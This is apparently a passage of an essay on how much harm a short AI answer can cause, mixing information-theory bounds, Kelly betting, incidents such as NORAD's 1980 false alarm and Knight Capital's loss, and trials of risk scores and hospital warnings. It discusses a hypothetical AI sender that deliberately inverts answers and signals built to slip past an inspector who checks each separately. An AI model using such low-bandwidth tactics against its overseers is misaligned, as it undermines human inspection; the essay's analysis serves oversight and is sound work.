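dr s tried to find the hidden costs by modelling the entire world as one long string of bits that changes by reversible steps, as the laws of physics do at the smallest scale. The smallest lock in this world compares two bits and, if they are equal, swaps two others. It takes three basic operations and uses up two bits of "fuel", which start in a known state and end up effectively random. Each operation involves three bits, so somebody who wants to use the lock has to know nine addresses. In a world of a million bits an address takes 20 bits, so that person needs to know 180 bits about the world's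 laws to control one bit.

The rules seem to take a lot of information to know, and Dr S found that this knowledge always exceeds the control gained if the rules are written out in full. But regular rules can be abbreviated. With a slightly more powerful basic operation, swapping a million bits one by one takes four addresses per swap, or 80 million bits of rules, while "Do the same for the next million bits" takes about 100 bits. Dr S concluded that nothing in principle limits how much control one bit of observation can give, provided that the world is already set up for it.

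A controller also needs fairly complete knowledge of the rules. In dr s's model, the part of the world a controller can track shrinks exponentially if it doesn't know some of the operations. With a million bits and 1% of the operations unknown, only about 37% of the tracked bits are still reliable after 100 million operations. This could make a long, delicate plan fail, but opening a gate takes few steps and little precision.

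One commenter objected that dr s had still undercounted the knowledge. Someone who learns the 40-bit login of the richest player in an online game can do a great deal in the game, but only because they already know how it works and what the account holds. Without that knowledge, the login would be just a string of characters. Another commenter made a similar point about a switch that decides between two futures: most of the work went into building the switch, and whoever flips it adds one bit.

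Both replies divide the credit sensibly, but they offer little reassurance to the people who live below the dam. Engineers built the gates decades ago, and the operator already knows what they do. The AI didn't have to supply either the gates or that knowledge, so limiting its answers doesn't affect them. The replies do suggest that an inspector should check which locks already exist within the receiver's reach and how much the receiver knows about using them. Many real systems hold back a prepared action until a short signal arrives.

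A receiver's instructions can contain a lot of knowledge. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, considered an environment with n states and m possible actions, and an observer who initially knows nothing about it, meaning that every way the environment might behave gets equal weight. They proved that a complete set of optimal instructions, with one definite action for each state, gives the observer exactly n log<sub>2</sub> m bits of information about the environment, for any goal that doesn't value all states equally. On these assumptions, an optimal handbook for a dam with 1,000 possible situations and four actions would contain 2,000 bits about how the dam behaves. If the AI's one-bit answer decides whether the operator uses that handbook, it also decides whether those 2,000 bits affect how the dam is run.

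### Aiming at a particular outcome

A controller can reduce entropy by making any outcome predictable, so a theorem about reaching a chosen outcome would be more relevant to safety. A research fellow at Dovetail Research, where Harwood and Altair work, proved such a theorem in 2026. It measures failure by the KL divergence between a goal distribution (how often each outcome should occur) and the distribution the controller achieves. If the goal is for one outcome to happen every time, the failure is the average of log<sub>2</sub>(1/s) across circumstances, where s is the chance of success in each one.

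Suppose it rains on half of all days, and somebody has to take an umbrella on rainy days and leave it at home on dry ones. With no forecast, the best policy by this measure is to toss a coin, which has a one-half chance of success in either weather and a failure of one bit. Always taking the umbrella would never succeed on dry days, which is infinitely bad by this measure. The theorem implies that somebody who gets it right every day must have at least one bit of information about the weather. If they sometimes get it wrong, a correction term weakens this conclusion.

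Touchette and Lloyd's theorem can't show even this much. Someone who stays home every day never goes out suitably equipped, so the outcome is perfectly predictable without a forecast. The theorem's open-loop term is therefore already as large as it could be.

The new theorem fits the dam better, but it treats good and bad goals alike. The minimum information it requires about the river is the same for setting the gates wrong every night as for setting them right. The theorem limits how far knowledge can improve the odds of reaching a goal, however much that goal involves. Setting the million-bit register to one particular message every time requires only the 50 bits of the password, because a controller that had the message but not the password would succeed about once in 2<sup>50</sup> attempts.

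### Kelly's gambler

Information does limit gain in one well-known case. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over a private wire before the bookmakers hear them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler bets everything he has on every game, and after N games he has 2<sup>N</sup> times his original capital. The wire carries one bit per game, so each bit doubles his capital.

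If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything is a mistake. Suppose it is right nine times in ten. Betting everything would give the highest expected capital, about 127,000 times the original after 20 games, but the gambler would have an 88% chance of being broke by then. Kelly instead maximised the long-run growth rate, the average of the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the capital changes. The best fraction to bet is then 80%, and with an error rate p and q = 1 − p the growth rate is

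G = 1 + p log<sub>2</sub> p + q log<sub>2</sub> q,

or about 0.53 doublings per game. This is exactly the mutual information between the wire's message and the result.

The same holds for a race with many horses. Suppose a bet on horse x returns 1/r(x) times the stake if x wins. A gambler with no wire does best to divide all his money among the horses in proportion to their chances, p(x), so a win for x multiplies his capital by p(x)/r(x). A gambler who has heard message y uses the updated chances, p(x|y), so his capital is multiplied by p(x|y)/r(x). The odds cancel in the ratio of the two, p(x|y)/p(x), and the average of its logarithm is the mutual information, I(X;Y). Barron and Cover, in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, extended this to stock markets in general, where the mutual information is an upper limit on the gain in growth rate, so each bit at most doubles the resulting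 wealth.

The theorem limits the number of doublings, but a doubling can be worth any amount. The table shows the most a bettor can gain from one perfect tip on an even-money bet.

| Capital before the tip | Capital after | Gain | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 1 doubling |
| 1 million | 2 million | 1 million | 1 doubling |
| 1,000 billion | 2,000 billion | 1,000 billion | 1 doubling |

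Kelly himself wrote that, with a perfect wire, the amount the gambler could make "would depend only on how much he chose to bet".

The theorem also assumes that the gambler knows how reliable the wire is. It limits how much he can gain from messages he interprets correctly, but not how much he can lose by trusting them too much. Suppose the messages are pure noise but the gambler thinks they are right 99% of the time. He puts 99% of his capital on whichever team the wire names and 1% on the other. The mutual information is zero, yet he loses about 80% of his capital per game in the long run. If the wire is always wrong, he loses 98% per game. If he trusted it completely, he would bet everything on the team it named, and the first wrong message would leave him with nothing left to bet.

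### Stretching the theorem to cover goals in general

*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) applies Kelly's argument to any agent that turns a resource, such as money or computing power, into progress towards a goal and reinvests what it gains. Its central theorem is that perceiving the world through some channel can raise the agent's growth rate by at most the mutual information between the world and what the agent perceives. Qian describes this as generalised Kelly and credits Barron and Cover with the original proof. The mathematics is the same as in the horse-race argument, and it is correct for agents that fit this description.

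Qian also tested the idea on language models with at most 8 billion parameters. Across 42 combinations of models and tasks, each extra bit of information in the models' answers was associated with about 0.95 bits of extra growth in a simulated bettor's wealth on questions not used for calibration. This is decent evidence that the relationship holds in practice, though Qian points out that measuring both quantities on the same questions would have made them equal by definition.

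In earlier versions of the paper, Qian claimed that the total growth of several agents could not exceed the information available about the world. Outside reviewers found a counterexample in which two agents see the same perfect signal and each bets their own money. Both grow at the full rate, so their total growth is twice the supposed maximum. Similarly, a one-bit answer from an AI can double a million separate fortunes if a million people hear it. The published bound applies only to agents who pool their money and knowledge and act as one.

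The paper also reports the opposite effect in an experiment with agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Qian designed two signals that were useless separately but worth one bit together, and the agents worked out how to combine them. An inspector who checked either signal alone would have found nothing in it useful to the receiver.

None of this limits the harm at the dam, because the operator, unlike Kelly's gambler, isn't reinvesting winnings. Kelly also considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week and never reinvest what he wins. He should then maximise his expected winnings each week, and the logarithm disappears from the problem. With a perfect wire, one bit would win him a dollar a week, or a million if she let him bet a million. The operator is in this position every evening, because the harm from a wrong answer is a fixed amount that doesn't depend on how the previous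 nights went. Qian also excludes goals where success depends only on whether a threshold is crossed, and the people downstream have such a goal, since what matters to them is whether the water rises above the top of the dam.

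## Finding out what the receiver stands ready to do

The word "open" moves the dam's gates only because the motor works and the operator is allowed to run it at night without approval. If the motor had seized, or if he needed a signature from a ministry that is closed at night, the AI could send the same bit every evening without releasing any water.

The answer only selects among responses that people have prepared, as the password did in the earlier counterexample. The ceiling of N times the random-answer baseline is calculated from the expected loss for each answer. To estimate those losses, an inspector has to find out what the receiver will do with each answer, including things that nobody remembers preparing.

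Three incidents show how this can go wrong. Two of them involve no AI, so a clever sender can't explain their outcomes. We can't use these incidents to estimate how often small signals have large effects, because they are well known for having had large effects.

### A 46-cent chip at NORAD

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Seconds later it showed many more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. In Hawaii, the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off.

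There were no missiles. The warning came from NORAD, the US and Canadian command that collects data from satellites and radars and passes warnings to other command posts. NORAD's computers continuously tested its lines by sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip in the communications equipment replaced some of the zeros with 2s. In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by one bit.

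Planners had written a procedure for this message long before, and the bomber crews had practised it, so nobody had to persuade the crews of anything. The planners had good reason to make the procedure fast, because a missile from a submarine near the coast can land in about ten minutes.

The response stopped because people checked other evidence. Officers at Strategic Air Command called NORAD, whose staff could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The numbers on the displays also kept changing and differed between command posts, which didn't fit a real attack. The officers on duty conferred, judged the warning false and stood the forces down. Engineers couldn't find the fault, so they left the equipment running. Three days later the false warning came back, the crews started their engines again, and the engineers traced the fault to the chip.

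The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (May 1981) that the whole computer system fell short of what missile warning required. It blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the task. In testimony four years later, GAO said that several false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It traced the warnings to lax test procedures and a chip worth 46 cents. Fixing the chip, the procedures and the test facilities cost more than $16 million.

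The false warning did little damage because the early steps, such as starting engines, were easy to reverse, and the last step, a nuclear strike, required the president's order. The telephone call to NORAD exposed the error because the sensor data there hadn't passed through the broken chip. The chip's nonsensical output also helped, but an assessor can't count on an AI to produce nonsense. A sender that understood the displays would have shown every command post the same plausible attack, and only the sensor data would have revealed that it was false.

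### A reused flag at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a large American stockbroker. Its automatic router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. Some orders carried a yes-or-no flag that had once switched on a trading function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2012 its programmers reused the flag to mark orders for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, and meant to delete the old code at the same time.

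The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had failed to copy the new software to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg.

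Power Peg originally used a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Programmers moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005 and never retested Power Peg, so the eighth server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute.

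A yes-or-no flag carries at most one bit, and all eight servers received the same flag. Someone testing it on one of the seven updated servers could have repeated the test a thousand times and found the flag harmless each time.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Between about eight o'clock that morning and the start of trading at half past nine, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alarms, and staff didn't usually read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

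Knight's attempt to stop the trading then made it worse. The firm had no written procedure for such an incident, so its technology staff searched for the fault while the market was open. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which meant that the flag now started Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time the orders stopped, the trades were binding, and Knight had to sell the shares at a loss. The SEC (2013) faulted the company for inadequate safeguards and for failing to review whether its controls worked. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC said was its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

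### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on Saturday, 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different mathematics and should withstand future quantum computers.

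No AI wrote this statement, and it is several paragraphs long. But an outsider learns very little about the weaknesses from it, hardly more than a "yes" to whether some widely used cryptography is weaker than people thought. Many receivers were already in a position to act on that answer. Standards bodies had published replacement algorithms, organisations had timetables for adopting them, and investors had money in assets that depend on cryptography.

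Most of what happened that week came before the statement, so it can't be credited to the statement. On Wednesday, 2 December, the National Security Agency, in a notice on protecting national security systems, told their operators to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The NSA (2026) cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government, and described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement with two other US agencies on the same day, the NSA assessed that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call for faster migration that day.

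In response to the same news, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advised most users to take a "measured approach" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). On Thursday, officials at the centre confirmed that an undisclosed discovery affected cryptography in use, but saw no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register included in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

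So the official statements came before the companies' announcement, and the influence partly ran the other way. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes Saturday's announcement as part of a coordinated effort by the companies and the US government to calm people down after a week of mixed messages. The NSA's notice can still be traced to the companies, because it cites what they had told the government in private. The discovery caused the notice, but Saturday's announcement came too late to have caused it.

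#### How much of Bitcoin's fall was due to the news

Bitcoin uses digital signatures based on elliptic-curve cryptography to prove that the owner of some coins has authorised a payment. On Thursday, the day after the NSA's notice, Bitcoin's price fell by about 13% and reached $50,926, the lowest since August 2024, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). An analyst quoted there attributed the selling "in significant part" to the notice.

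The companies' statement can't have caused Thursday's fall in Bitcoin's price, because they published it two days later. It also can't explain the further fall between Thursday and Saturday. Around the time of the statement, Bitcoin stood at about $43,300, 15% below Thursday's low. It then rose to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). If the statement affected the price that day, it seems to have raised it by about 3% for a few hours.

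The NSA's notice is a much better candidate, but it wasn't the only one. Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026) relays a CoinDesk report that listed two other causes: renewed talk of a rise in US interest rates, and transfers of coins from wallets that had been inactive since Bitcoin's earliest days. Interest rates have nothing to do with cryptography. The transfers are harder to classify, because the wallets' owners moved the coins to newer, more secure addresses a few hours after the notice. If the notice prompted the transfers, they were one of the ways it lowered the price, and counting them as a separate cause would understate its effect.

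Some of the selling was automatic. Many traders bet on Bitcoin with borrowed money, and an exchange closes such a bet when the price moves too far against it. Inquisitr put the value of these forced closures, across all cryptocurrencies, at more than $2.2 billion in 24 hours. Each forced sale pushes the price down a little further and can trigger the next. Nobody can say what share of the fall the notice caused, because nobody knows what the price would have been that Thursday with the same interest-rate news and no notice.

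#### Migration dates

Several deadlines were set before December. Otto reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the federal deadline for post-quantum migration from 2035 to 2030, and that Google had already set itself a target of 2029. Before the notice, the NSA had also required new national security purchases to be quantum-resistant from 1 January.

The companies' statement gives new dates only for the companies themselves. Even those dates probably result more from the discovery than from the announcement, since a company that knows its cryptography is weak has a reason to replace it whether or not it tells anyone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards in the US, promised a faster timetable on 3 December, before the companies made their statement. Other organisations may yet bring their dates forward because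 of the announcement, but it is too soon to tell after only a few days.

#### What withholding the methods achieved

Keeping the methods secret has so far protected against attackers who would need them. On 4 December, int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) noted that no public paper explained what was wrong with P-256, the elliptic curve at the centre of the speculation. A thief who wanted to forge signatures would have had to rediscover the attack. Nobody outside can say how long this protection will last. Other laboratories also have capable models and now know there is something to look for.

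The likely target was much harder to hide. In guidance accompanying its notice, the NSA told operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, and gave elliptic curves other than two larger ones as an example. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concluded from a close reading of the guidance that same day that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026).

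Leaving an algorithm off the list doesn't imply that it is insecure, because the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, as Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?*. But other hints of insecurity soon followed. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. By Saturday morning, before the companies published their statement, Cook (2026) was asking in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* how strong 256-bit curves would be if the rumours were true.

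The algorithm's name leaked more easily than the method of attacking it because the name is much shorter. Picking one algorithm from a list of sixteen takes four bits, which a few lines of official advice can easily reveal, while explaining a new mathematical attack takes pages. A thief needs that full explanation, but an investor deciding whether to sell Bitcoin needs only a hint that something is wrong, which can take fewer than four bits. Withholding the methods therefore limited what attackers could do but did not affect how investors responded.

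The NSA's notice also left people to guess the rest of its meaning, as any very short message does, and they could guess wrong. Otto's report linked the notice to papers about lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, that Anthropic had published two days earlier. The companies later said the two were unrelated. Someone who believed the link might have put off moving to the new standards, which is the opposite of what the NSA wanted. Soghoian (2026) feared instead that organisations would panic and rush, and pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a hurried migration costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems.

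### Questions about the receiver

An inspector can ask the following questions about a receiver before she knows anything about the AI. She should ask them separately for each answer the AI is permitted to give, because the receiver may respond very differently to each one.

1. What happens automatically? The list should include everything the equipment can still do, even if nobody means to use it. It therefore has to come from tests on every machine that will receive the answer, and the manual isn't enough. At the dam, the gate controller might still contain a storm programme that a previous contractor installed. Other people who hear the answer belong on the list too. An electricity trader might have programmed his computers to buy power whenever the dam's log shows "open".

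2. Who can halt it? The inspector needs a name, and some evidence that this person will be awake, has the authority and has practised. Full access to the machinery isn't enough, as Knight's engineers found. Sometimes there is no such person. Bitcoin trades day and night on exchanges in many countries, and nobody can halt all of them. The dam operator can reverse a wrong "stay closed" by opening the gates, but that is also the answer after which he is most likely to go to bed.

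3. How long do they have? Somebody has to notice the mistake, decide what to do and do it, all before the harm occurs. Suppose the operator gets his answer at nine in the evening, a flood would go over the top of the dam at two in the morning, and the gates take 90 minutes to open. He has until half past twelve. If he next checks the water level at one, he has no time at all, although the control panel gives him five hours. Where harm builds up steadily, the delay sets its size. At $10 million a minute, Knight would have lost about $50 million if it had stopped after five minutes.

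4. Can they undo it? This often changes partway through. Closed gates are easy to open until half past twelve, and after that the decision is final. Water that has gone through open gates never comes back, so a wrong "open" gets more expensive with every minute but never becomes a catastrophe. Some losses are already final when people learn of them. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in order to decrypt it later, and upgrading the encryption next year won't protect what they have already copied.

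5. What independent evidence do they consult? Evidence is independent only if it reaches the receiver without passing through the AI or the AI's own sources. If the AI bases its forecast on the same river gauge that the operator checks, a broken gauge misleads both of them. Somebody also has to look at the evidence and be ready to act on it, or it ends up like Knight's 97 emails.

A receiver who checks only the answer that looks dangerous can still lose heavily from the other one. Suppose the dam operator buys a gauge that warns of nine floods in ten and never gives a false alarm. He checks it only when the AI answers "stay closed", because that answer could drown the valley, and he opens the gates if the gauge shows a flood coming. An AI that always inverts the truth now costs him 2 million a night in missed floods instead of 20 million. But on dry nights it answers "open" and he obeys without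 checking, which costs 49 million a night on average and brings the total to 51 million. With the gauge and no AI, he would lose only 2 million, so all the extra harm from asking comes from the answer he thought was too safe to check.

Changing what the receiver does can therefore reduce or increase the harm without any change to the AI's output. Power Peg lost its counter in 2005, so an earlier test showing that it stopped on time would no longer have been valid. The inspector at the dam has to ask her questions again whenever someone updates the gate controller, rewrites the operator's instructions or moves a gauge, even if the AI and its two answers stay the same.

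## Testing the effect of short AI answers in trials

An inspector who has listed what a receiver might do with each answer can check part of her list by experiment. Researchers have run such experiments on judges, doctors, nurses and schools that receive a score, a label or a warning from a computer. In the cleanest design, researchers randomly choose which cases come with the computer's output, so the two groups differ only by chance and by the output. They then compare the groups' outcomes to estimate the system's average effect.

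These trials randomize only whether the receiver sees the output. The computer still produces the output in its usual way, so the trials provide limited evidence about a system that is trying to cause harm.

None of the systems was a very capable AI, and the simplest was a points formula that a clerk could apply by hand. But they all gave short answers to people with power over others, and researchers measured the outcomes.

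### Bail scores in Dane County

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the arrested person may go free until the trial. The judge usually chooses between a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before release. Some courts give the judge a Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Local rules then convert these into a recommendation.

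The scores and the flag have 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 combinations. A recommendation of either signature bond or cash bail doubles that to 144, or about 7.2 bits. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation had four levels, which could add one more bit. The printout also listed the criminal history behind the scores.

The county's trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and the judge got the PSA only if the number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year.

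| | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Small cash bail | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Large cash bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |

The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group. New crime was 0.7 percentage points less common with the PSA. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts (a range whose method captures the true value in 95% of trials) runs from 4.7 points less to 3.4 points more, so the trial could have missed a real effect of a few points. Imai and colleagues also saw hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men the PSA rated as risky, and shifts like these partly cancel in an average.

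In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) used all 30 months of cases and two years of follow-up, and did find an effect on decisions. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 58% got a signature bond when the court didn't have the PSA and 45% when it did. But across all cases, 28% of people committed a new crime when the court had the PSA and 27% when it didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates and days in jail didn't change significantly either.

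Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The scores may have been poor predictors, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Bail decisions may also have little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after one bail decision but not after a stricter one, and that the rest would behave the same whatever the court decided.

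Some arithmetic shows how much the second explanation could account for. In the framework that Imai and colleagues use, the reduction in crime equals

(share of people whose behaviour depends on bail) × (rise in the share of those people who get bail).

Suppose 5% of the people with a score of 5 respond to bail, and the PSA raised their chance of cash bail by the same 13 percentage points as everyone else's. Then new crime in this group would fall by 0.05 × 0.13 = 0.0065, or about two-thirds of a percentage point. A trial would need nearly 150,000 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a change this small. The seven bits changed some of the court's decisions, but those decisions had little effect on what people did next.

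### The same scores in Utah

A trial of the PSA in four Utah counties found a different effect on judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases, again counting only first arrests. The judges made the first decision about bail from an electronic file, with no hearing and no lawyers. They released 18.3% of people without asking for cash when they didn't have the PSA and 23.6% when they did, a difference of 5.3 percentage points (95% interval roughly 3.7 to 6.9).

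The PSA made decisions harsher for high scorers in Dane County and more lenient overall in Utah. Both places used the same scores, but they had different judges and different local rules for recommendations. Dane County's court already gave signature bonds in about three-quarters of cases. Utah's judges demanded cash in more than four-fifths of cases, although the PSA recommended release in about two-thirds, so a judge who gave it more weight would usually become more lenient. Even when the file included a recommendation for release, Utah's judges demanded cash in 72% of cases.

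The extra releases had no detectable effect on crime. Over two years, about 16.3% of people had a new arrest or citation when the judge hadn't seen the PSA, and 17.1% when the judge had. The interval for the difference runs from 0.6 percentage points lower with the PSA to 2.3 points higher.

Court records alone can mislead about the effects of short AI answers. Among people the PSA recommended for release whose judges hadn't seen it, 14.0% of those given cash bail were arrested again, compared with 9.8% of those the judge released. Bail may not have caused the difference, because judges demand cash from people who worry them. Before-and-after figures can mislead in the same way. In New Jersey, pretrial detention fell by 67% after the state adopted algorithmic risk scores, but Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, warn that such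 successes are hard to separate from the effects of wider prosecution reforms happening at the same time.

### Dropout labels in Wisconsin's schools

Wisconsin's education department uses its Dropout Early Warning System to score pupils in grades 5 to 8 on their risk of not finishing high school on time. The system sorts the pupils into three risk groups, so a pupil's label carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. High-school counsellors use the ratings to decide which new pupils to look at first.

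*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used the cut-offs between risk groups to estimate the labels' effect, because the labels were not assigned at random. Two pupils with scores just either side of a cut-off are nearly identical, but one of them gets a label of higher risk. If graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the label is the likely cause, because the score barely changes there. This design, called a regression discontinuity, measures the effect only for pupils near the cut-off.

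The data covered more than 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021. A higher-risk label may have raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% interval ran from −2% to 12%, which is consistent with either a useful effect or none. The estimate was still inconclusive when Perdomo and colleagues looked only at schools that actively used the system.

The labels predicted graduation well. About 97% of pupils with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with 70% of those with a high-risk label. But a label doesn't provide tutoring or other help. The department recommends that schools start with the high-risk group but doesn't require it, and Perdomo and colleagues suspect that many schools lack the guidance or money to help the pupils who are flagged. They also found that a pupil's school and district predict dropping out almost as well as the full set of personal data. Five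 schools account for a tenth of all the state's dropouts, and their staff presumably already knew they had a problem.

Randomised trials elsewhere also found little effect. One, reviewed by Perdomo and colleagues, covered 73 schools with about 38,000 students and gave roughly half of the schools a warning system. After a year, the schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. By contrast, a six-year trial cited by Liu and colleagues found that an advising programme that used data raised the graduation rate at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the whole programme, so we can't tell how much the data contributed, but the students it identified did get an adviser.

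### Warnings about hospital patients

In hospitals, warnings of about one bit have had larger effects. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the patient's risk of dying. The doctor received a warning if the risk passed a fixed threshold, as it did for about one patient in ten. The presence or absence of a warning carries at most one bit, and about 0.47 bits on average if one patient in ten triggers it. The doctors also received an AI report, so the total information they received was higher.

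The trial had 15,965 patients under 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the warning group died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The hazard ratio was 0.83, meaning that patients in the warning group died at 83% of the rate of the others. Its 95% interval, 0.70 to 0.99, only just excludes no effect. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). If the whole benefit came from the tenth of patients who passed the threshold, every 14 warnings prevented about one death.

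These warnings went to people who could order intensive care, and high-risk patients in the warning group received more of it. Lin and colleagues say it is still unclear exactly how the warnings saved lives. Deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but the size of the effect is uncertain, as the hazard ratio could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.56. Thirteen of the authors may profit if other hospitals use the system. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* found no other randomised trial with lower mortality as its main result, so this one shouldn't be taken as typical.

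A very similar warning had no such effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a trial of an AI that looks for signs that the heart pumps out too little blood with each beat. The natural next step after such a warning is an ultrasound scan of the heart, which doctors ordered for 17.1% of patients in the AI group and 17.3% of the others (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.92 to 1.09). Within 30 days, 4.3% of the AI group and 4.5% of the others had died (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17). These were secondary measures, but they are consistent with each other, since a warning that doesn't lead to more scans has one less way to prevent deaths.

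Warnings can speed up treatment if a hospital already has a procedure for responding to them. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, another review, describes a trial with 43,234 patients in which an AI checked ECGs for a kind of heart attack that requires urgently reopening a blocked artery. The median time from arrival in the emergency department to treatment fell from 96 minutes to 82. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about two in a thousand trials.

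### Three colours on a hospital screen

The largest reported effect came from the CONCERN early warning system, which estimates whether a hospital patient will get worse in the next 24 hours and shows a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. One colour carries at most 1.58 bits. The system updates the icon every hour, so a day's colours could carry up to 38 bits, though the real figure must be far lower if most patients stay the same colour for hours. Doctors and nurses can also double-click the icon to see the reasons for the estimate.

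CONCERN bases its estimate on how nurses keep records. A nurse who is worried about a patient checks more often and writes more notes than the rules require. The icon a doctor sees therefore partly reflects a worry that a nurse on the ward already had.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 hospital units instead of individual patients, so that either everyone working on a unit saw the icons or no one did. The trial ran for a year at each of two American health systems and covered 60,893 hospital stays. There were 181 deaths in the units with icons (0.55% of stays) and 265 in the others (0.95%). The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.644 (95% interval 0.532 to 0.778), a 35.6% reduction in the hazard of death. NEJM Journal Watch converts the result to one death avoided for every 250 patients.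 *Nature Medicine* later published the trial, and the American Medical Informatics Association cites the same 35.6% reduction from that version.

Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter (hazard ratio 1.249, interval 1.093 to 1.426). The icon probably helped partly by leading doctors to move patients before it was too late. But the extra transfers also complicate the count of deaths, because the analysis stopped following each patient at the first serious event (death, sepsis, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer). A patient who died in intensive care after an unplanned transfer therefore counts as a transfer and not as a death.

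The adjusted ratios imply that the icon units had about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers than they would otherwise have had. The way of counting could cancel the whole benefit only if nearly all the extra transferred patients died, which is hard to believe. Some of the benefit probably came from earlier treatment on the ward, because the transfers could explain all of it only if nearly every one saved a life. The true reduction may be smaller than 35.6%. The trial also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, in cities in one region of the United States.

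### Comparing the effects with the bits

The table gives the maximum number of bits in the output each time the receiver sees it, and the relative change in one outcome. The bit count excludes any supporting details.

| Output | Maximum bits | Outcome | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
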